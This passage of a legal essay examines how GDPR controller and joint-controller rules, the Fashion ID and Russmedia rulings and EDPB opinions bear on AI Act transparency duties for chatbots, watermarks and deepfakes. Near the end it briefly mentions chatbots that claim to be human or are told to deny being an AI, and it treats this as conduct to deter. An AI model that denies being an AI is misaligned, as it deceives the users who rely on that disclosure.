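When customers ask a bank's chatbot about a mortgage, they enter their salaries and debts. The bank is the controller because it chose to advise customers this way and decides what happens to this information. The software company that runs the chatbot is a processor if it uses the chats only as the bank instructs.

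As a data controller, the bank must tell customers who it is, why it wants their data and who else will receive it. Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to do so when it obtains the data from the customers themselves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, confirms this in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). If the data comes from another source, Article 14 normally gives the controller up to a month to provide the information. A controller can sometimes process data without consent because it has a "legitimate interest", such as preventing fraud. It must then tell people what that interest is, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026).

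The customer is therefore entitled to two notices in the same chat window. The software company owes the AI-interaction notice under the AI Act, and the bank owes the privacy notice under the GDPR. If Emma decided on mortgage applications without human involvement, the bank would also have to explain the logic behind the decisions. It would then come close to having to disclose the AI itself, which Article 50(1) of the AI Act doesn't require it to do.

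Article 28 of the GDPR entitles the bank to more help from its supplier than Article 50 of the AI Act gives an app company that needs a text watermark. The software company must assist the bank, give it the information it needs to show that it complies, and allow audits. If the software company rents its language model from a lab, it needs the bank's permission to send the chats there, and it must bind the lab to the same data protection obligations. The bank's terms therefore reach the model provider through the software company, whereas California's original licence rule had the model provider impose terms on companies downstream.

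A contract can't give a company a role that contradicts the facts. If the software company used the mortgage chats to train a chatbot for other banks, it would become a controller for that training, even if its contract listed it as a processor. It would then need its own legal basis and have to inform the customers.

### The shop with the Like button

Fashion ID, a German online clothing shop, put Facebook's Like button on its website. When someone opened the site, their browser fetched the button from Facebook, sending the company data such as the computer's IP address. This happened even if the visitor had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. A consumer association sued the shop for allowing this without informing visitors or getting their consent.

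The shop never saw the data and couldn't influence what Facebook did with it. But in its *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concluded that the shop could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, subject to the German court's check of the facts. The shop wasn't in principle a controller for anything Facebook did afterwards.

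In its full judgment, the CJEU (2019) gave two main reasons for treating the shop as a joint controller. The shop had a decisive influence on the collection, because Facebook wouldn't have received the data without the button. The shop also benefited, because the button gave its products more publicity on Facebook. Joint controllers aren't necessarily equally responsible, since they may take part at different stages and to different degrees. A court has to assess each one's liability separately.

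The shop therefore had to tell visitors that it collected their data and sent it to Facebook, but not how Facebook later used it. A company must give people this information when it collects their data, and at that moment visitors are on the shop's website. The CJEU applied the same reasoning to consent and held that the shop should obtain it, because asking later through Facebook wouldn't protect visitors in time.

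De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021), in *Fashion ID and Decisively Influencing Facebook Plugins*, summarise the judgment as binding the website operator to both duties. However, the court wrote that the duty to inform falls "also" on the operator, so Facebook keeps its own duty. Facebook's duty matters because the operator can explain only part of what happens to the data.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *The perils of plug-ins for website operators* raises the problem of how a shop can inform visitors properly if it doesn't know what Facebook wants the data for. Limiting the shop's duty to its own stage of the processing makes the duty manageable, but visitors then learn only that their data goes to Facebook and have to find out from Facebook what happens next. That is a lot to expect of people without a Facebook account, although the CJEU thought the shop's responsibility towards them was, if anything,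 greater.

The case arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of a controller has hardly changed. Article 26 of the GDPR adds that joint controllers must make the essence of their arrangement available to the people whose data they process. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, whatever the arrangement.

### The same reasoning for a rented model

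When a small company builds a companion chatbot on a lab's model, users' messages pass through the company's servers to the lab, which generates the replies.

| What the lab does with the messages | Lab's likely role | What the app company must tell users |
|---|---|---|
| Only generates replies for the app | Processor | How it uses their messages, including that the lab receives them |
| Also trains its own models on them, in return for a lower price | Joint controller for the transfer, sole controller for the training | The same, plus that the lab receives the messages for its own purposes |

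The discount in the second row resembles the publicity that Fashion ID got from the button. The case for holding the app company responsible is even stronger than it was for the shop, because the app company handles the messages itself. It would have to tell users that it sends their messages to a company that trains on them, but it wouldn't have to describe the lab's training methods. The lab would have to inform users about the training.

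A similar rule for marking would make each company responsible for the stages it controls. For a newsletter, the lab would add the text watermark, and the app company would keep it intact and sign the file. Article 50(2) makes the app company responsible for all three tasks.

An app company couldn't use the Fashion ID reasoning to escape responsibility for a missing watermark. The shop in that case had no control over what visitors' browsers sent to Facebook, but it shared responsibility because it had chosen to embed Facebook's button. An app company likewise chooses which model to rent, so it would share responsibility with the lab that made the model.

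If responsibility is divided by stage, an authority that finds an unmarked newsletter would have to work out whether the lab never added the mark or the app destroyed it, and each company could blame the other. The GDPR deals with this problem for compensation. Each controller or processor that is responsible for the harm is liable for all of it, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares from them. A marking rule could similarly let the authority order either company to fix the problem.

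### A marketplace that publishes other people's advertisements

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on the Romanian website publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her EUR 7,000. A higher court then ruled for Russmedia because it considered the company a mere host. The next court to hear the case asked the CJEU for guidance.

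In December 2025, the CJEU held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) sets out what such a marketplace must do:

1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, for example about someone's sex life, before publishing them.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes.
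3. If not, refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies.
4. Take security measures to stop other websites from copying such advertisements.

The marketplace couldn't avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that protect hosts from liability for their users' content.

Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains why the CJEU didn't treat Russmedia as a neutral host. Its terms of use let it copy, modify and distribute users' advertisements and pass them to partners, so it wasn't publishing them only for the advertiser. It also allowed anonymous advertisements and set the parameters for how they spread. In a passage reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' summary, *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), the CJEU considered a violation very likely when the advertiser can stay anonymous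 and isn't the person whose data appear in the advertisement.

The claim about the woman counted as sensitive data even though it was false. The same should hold for a deepfake that shows a real person in an invented sexual scene. Under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes such a deepfake isn't a deployer and doesn't have to label it. But the GDPR requires a marketplace like Russmedia to look for such content before publication and normally refuse to publish it, whether or not it was made with AI.

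This strongly protects against a narrow group of fakes. The checks in the ruling wouldn't apply to the perfume video because, although the actress's face is personal data, the video reveals nothing about her health, sex life or other sensitive matters. The duty is also to keep content offline rather than label it, so it wouldn't inform viewers about the AI-generated content that the platform does publish.

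It is unclear how many other platforms the ruling covers. Woods points out that many sites have equally broad terms of use, allow anonymous posts and earn advertising money from what users publish. The CJEU seems to list these features as alternatives, so one of them alone might be enough. But the ruling also depended on the sensitive data in the advertisement, and it concerned an older hosting directive, which is worded differently from today's Digital Services Act.

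The checks may also be hard to reconcile with other rights. A site probably has to scan every advertisement to find the few with sensitive data, although EU law prohibits general monitoring of users' content. The CJEU said its requirements weren't general monitoring, but Woods notes that the court didn't explain why. Checking advertisers' identities would also make it harder to post anonymously, even for people with good reasons to do so.

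The AI Act and the GDPR treat platforms differently partly because they regulate different acts. Article 50(4) applies to whoever uses an AI system to make a deepfake, while Russmedia's duties under the GDPR came from publishing the data. If the perfume brand reposts a fan's deepfake of the actress, Article 50(4) probably doesn't require it to label the video. But under the GDPR, publishing her likeness for its own advertising makes the brand a controller, so it needs a legal basis regardless of who made the video. If the labelling duty covered commercial publication as well as the use of AI, the brand would have to label the repost.

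### Companies that make products but handle no data

A company that only makes software for others to use isn't a controller or processor of the data those users put into it. Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design, but only from controllers. Recital 78 says only that makers of products "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account and make sure that controllers and processors can meet their obligations. A recital explains a law but doesn't create duties. The European Commission similarly encourages but doesn't require model providers to help system providers with marking.

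The gap is narrower in the GDPR, because a lab often handles personal data itself.

| What the lab does | GDPR | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its model for other companies' apps and receives their users' messages | Duties as a processor, or as a controller for its own uses | None |
| Trains a model on personal data | Duties as a controller for the training | None |
| Publishes weights that others run on their own computers | Probably none for what those users do | None if it publishes only a model |

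A controller must also use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. This gives labs a commercial reason to build products that comply, at least if their customers are large enough to negotiate. A small app company usually has to accept the lab's standard contract and remains responsible for choosing that lab.

The duty to inform works less well for training, because the lab has usually had no contact with the people in its data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, cover companies that collect training data from websites or hire others to do it. These companies might not have to inform each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A notice on the lab's website is much easier to provide, but people whose old forum posts are in the training data have little reason to look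 there.

### What a company must check before it uses another company's model

In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB what happens if a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully and another company then uses that model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says the second company has to do some checking of its own. The Opinion calls this company the controller deploying the model, which under the AI Act could be either a system provider, such as an app company, or a deployer.

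Data protection duties depend heavily on whether the model still contains personal data. People can sometimes extract facts about individuals from a model's weights, even though the weights don't store records as a database does. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, both for someone with direct access to the model and for someone who can only send it questions. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

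If a model was trained unlawfully but is truly anonymous, the training shouldn't affect whether the model can lawfully be used later. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users type in. Authorities should examine the developer's documentation and tests rather than rely on its claim that the model is anonymous.

If the model isn't anonymous, the company using it should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should consider where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. For Emma, the bank could search for rulings against the lab, ask about the sources of the training data and keep a record of the answers.

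The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. The European Data Protection Board says that authorities may take this declaration into account but needn't treat it as conclusive.

The check also protects the app company's business. An authority can order a developer to delete unlawfully processed data or, if the case warrants it, the whole model. An app company whose product depends on that model might then have to replace it at short notice.

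The EDPB's approach would help with the fine-tuner that trained a customer service model on a million old chats and only rents out the result. Article 50 doesn't require this firm to tell its customers what it added. But the chats contain the names and problems of real people, so an app company that rents the model should ask where the chats came from. The app company would then learn that human employees wrote half of each conversation, which is a good reason to test whether the model claims to be human. However, the Opinion gives the app company no right to an answer, and if the fine-tuner refuses, the company's main option is to choose another supplier.

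A company that relies on a legitimate interest has to weigh it against people's rights, and measures that reduce the harm can change the outcome. The EDPB's Opinion gives watermarking of AI output as an example. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count, but a watermark that the AI Act requires arguably could. This gives companies only a modest incentive to watermark, since they can choose other measures, such as filters that stop the model from revealing personal data.

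The EDPB and the European Commission are also preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a draft would follow within months. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* later said that the final version could come by the end of 2026 and would cover transparency, among other topics. No draft seems to have appeared by early December. It would help if the guidelines explained whether the bank and the software company may combine their two notices, and who is responsible if the combined notice is wrong.

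### Which ideas would suit AI transparency

Assigning roles based on facts would work well in cases where one company undermines another party's disclosure. If duties followed actual influence, the bank would share responsibility for Emma's AI-interaction notice, and its contract with the software company could not change that.

The drawback of a test based on actual influence is that companies can't always predict the result. Anyone can read the name on a product, but website operators learned only from a court ruling that a small button made them joint controllers. It would be better to keep the AI Act's name test for the main duty and use the influence test for companies that remove a notice or tell a chatbot to deny being an AI.

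The GDPR also supports having whoever deals with the person give the notice. The bank can tell customers that Emma is an AI without understanding how the language model works. The social network deals with the person viewing the hotel picture, but it doesn't know that AI made the beach. It can pass on the information in a mark, so its notice would be only as good as the information it received from the app company, much as Fashion ID could report only the stage it knew about.

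Notices also need enforcement. Data protection authorities chose the duty to inform as the subject of their coordinated enforcement action for 2026, and the law firm Schjødt expects them to check more than whether the paperwork exists. Authorities are still checking compliance with this duty eight years after the GDPR took effect, so a new transparency duty is unlikely to work without similar checks.

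The GDPR can't replace Article 50 of the AI Act, because much misleading AI content contains no personal data. An AI-generated picture of a hotel may show only a building and a beach, an AI-written article about vaccines may not mention any individual, and an invented fashion model has no personal data to protect.

Even when the content shows a real person, the GDPR protects that person, not the audience. If the perfume brand told the actress exactly how it would use her likeness and got her written consent, it would have met its main duties to her, but viewers could still believe that she took part in the filming.

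A system based on function is hardest to apply to models with downloadable weights. A contract with a processor or an arrangement between joint controllers requires companies that know each other, and Black Forest Labs has no way to make one with the hotel guest who downloads its image model. The company probably doesn't decide the purpose of her processing, even though it arguably has a decisive influence on her fake photograph, which she couldn't have made without the weights. Black Forest Labs doesn't know what she wants to make and receives nothing when she makes it, whereas Facebook and the shop shared an interest in each transfer of data, and Facebook received that data.

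Both the GDPR and the AI Act exempt purely personal activities, but the GDPR's exemption may be less likely to cover the guest. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that publishing personal data online for an unlimited number of people isn't purely personal. If her picture showed an identifiable hotel employee beside the dirty pool, she could be a controller under the GDPR, although the European Commission would still exempt her from labelling the picture under the AI Act. Her being a controller would help the employee only if somebody could find out who posted the picture.
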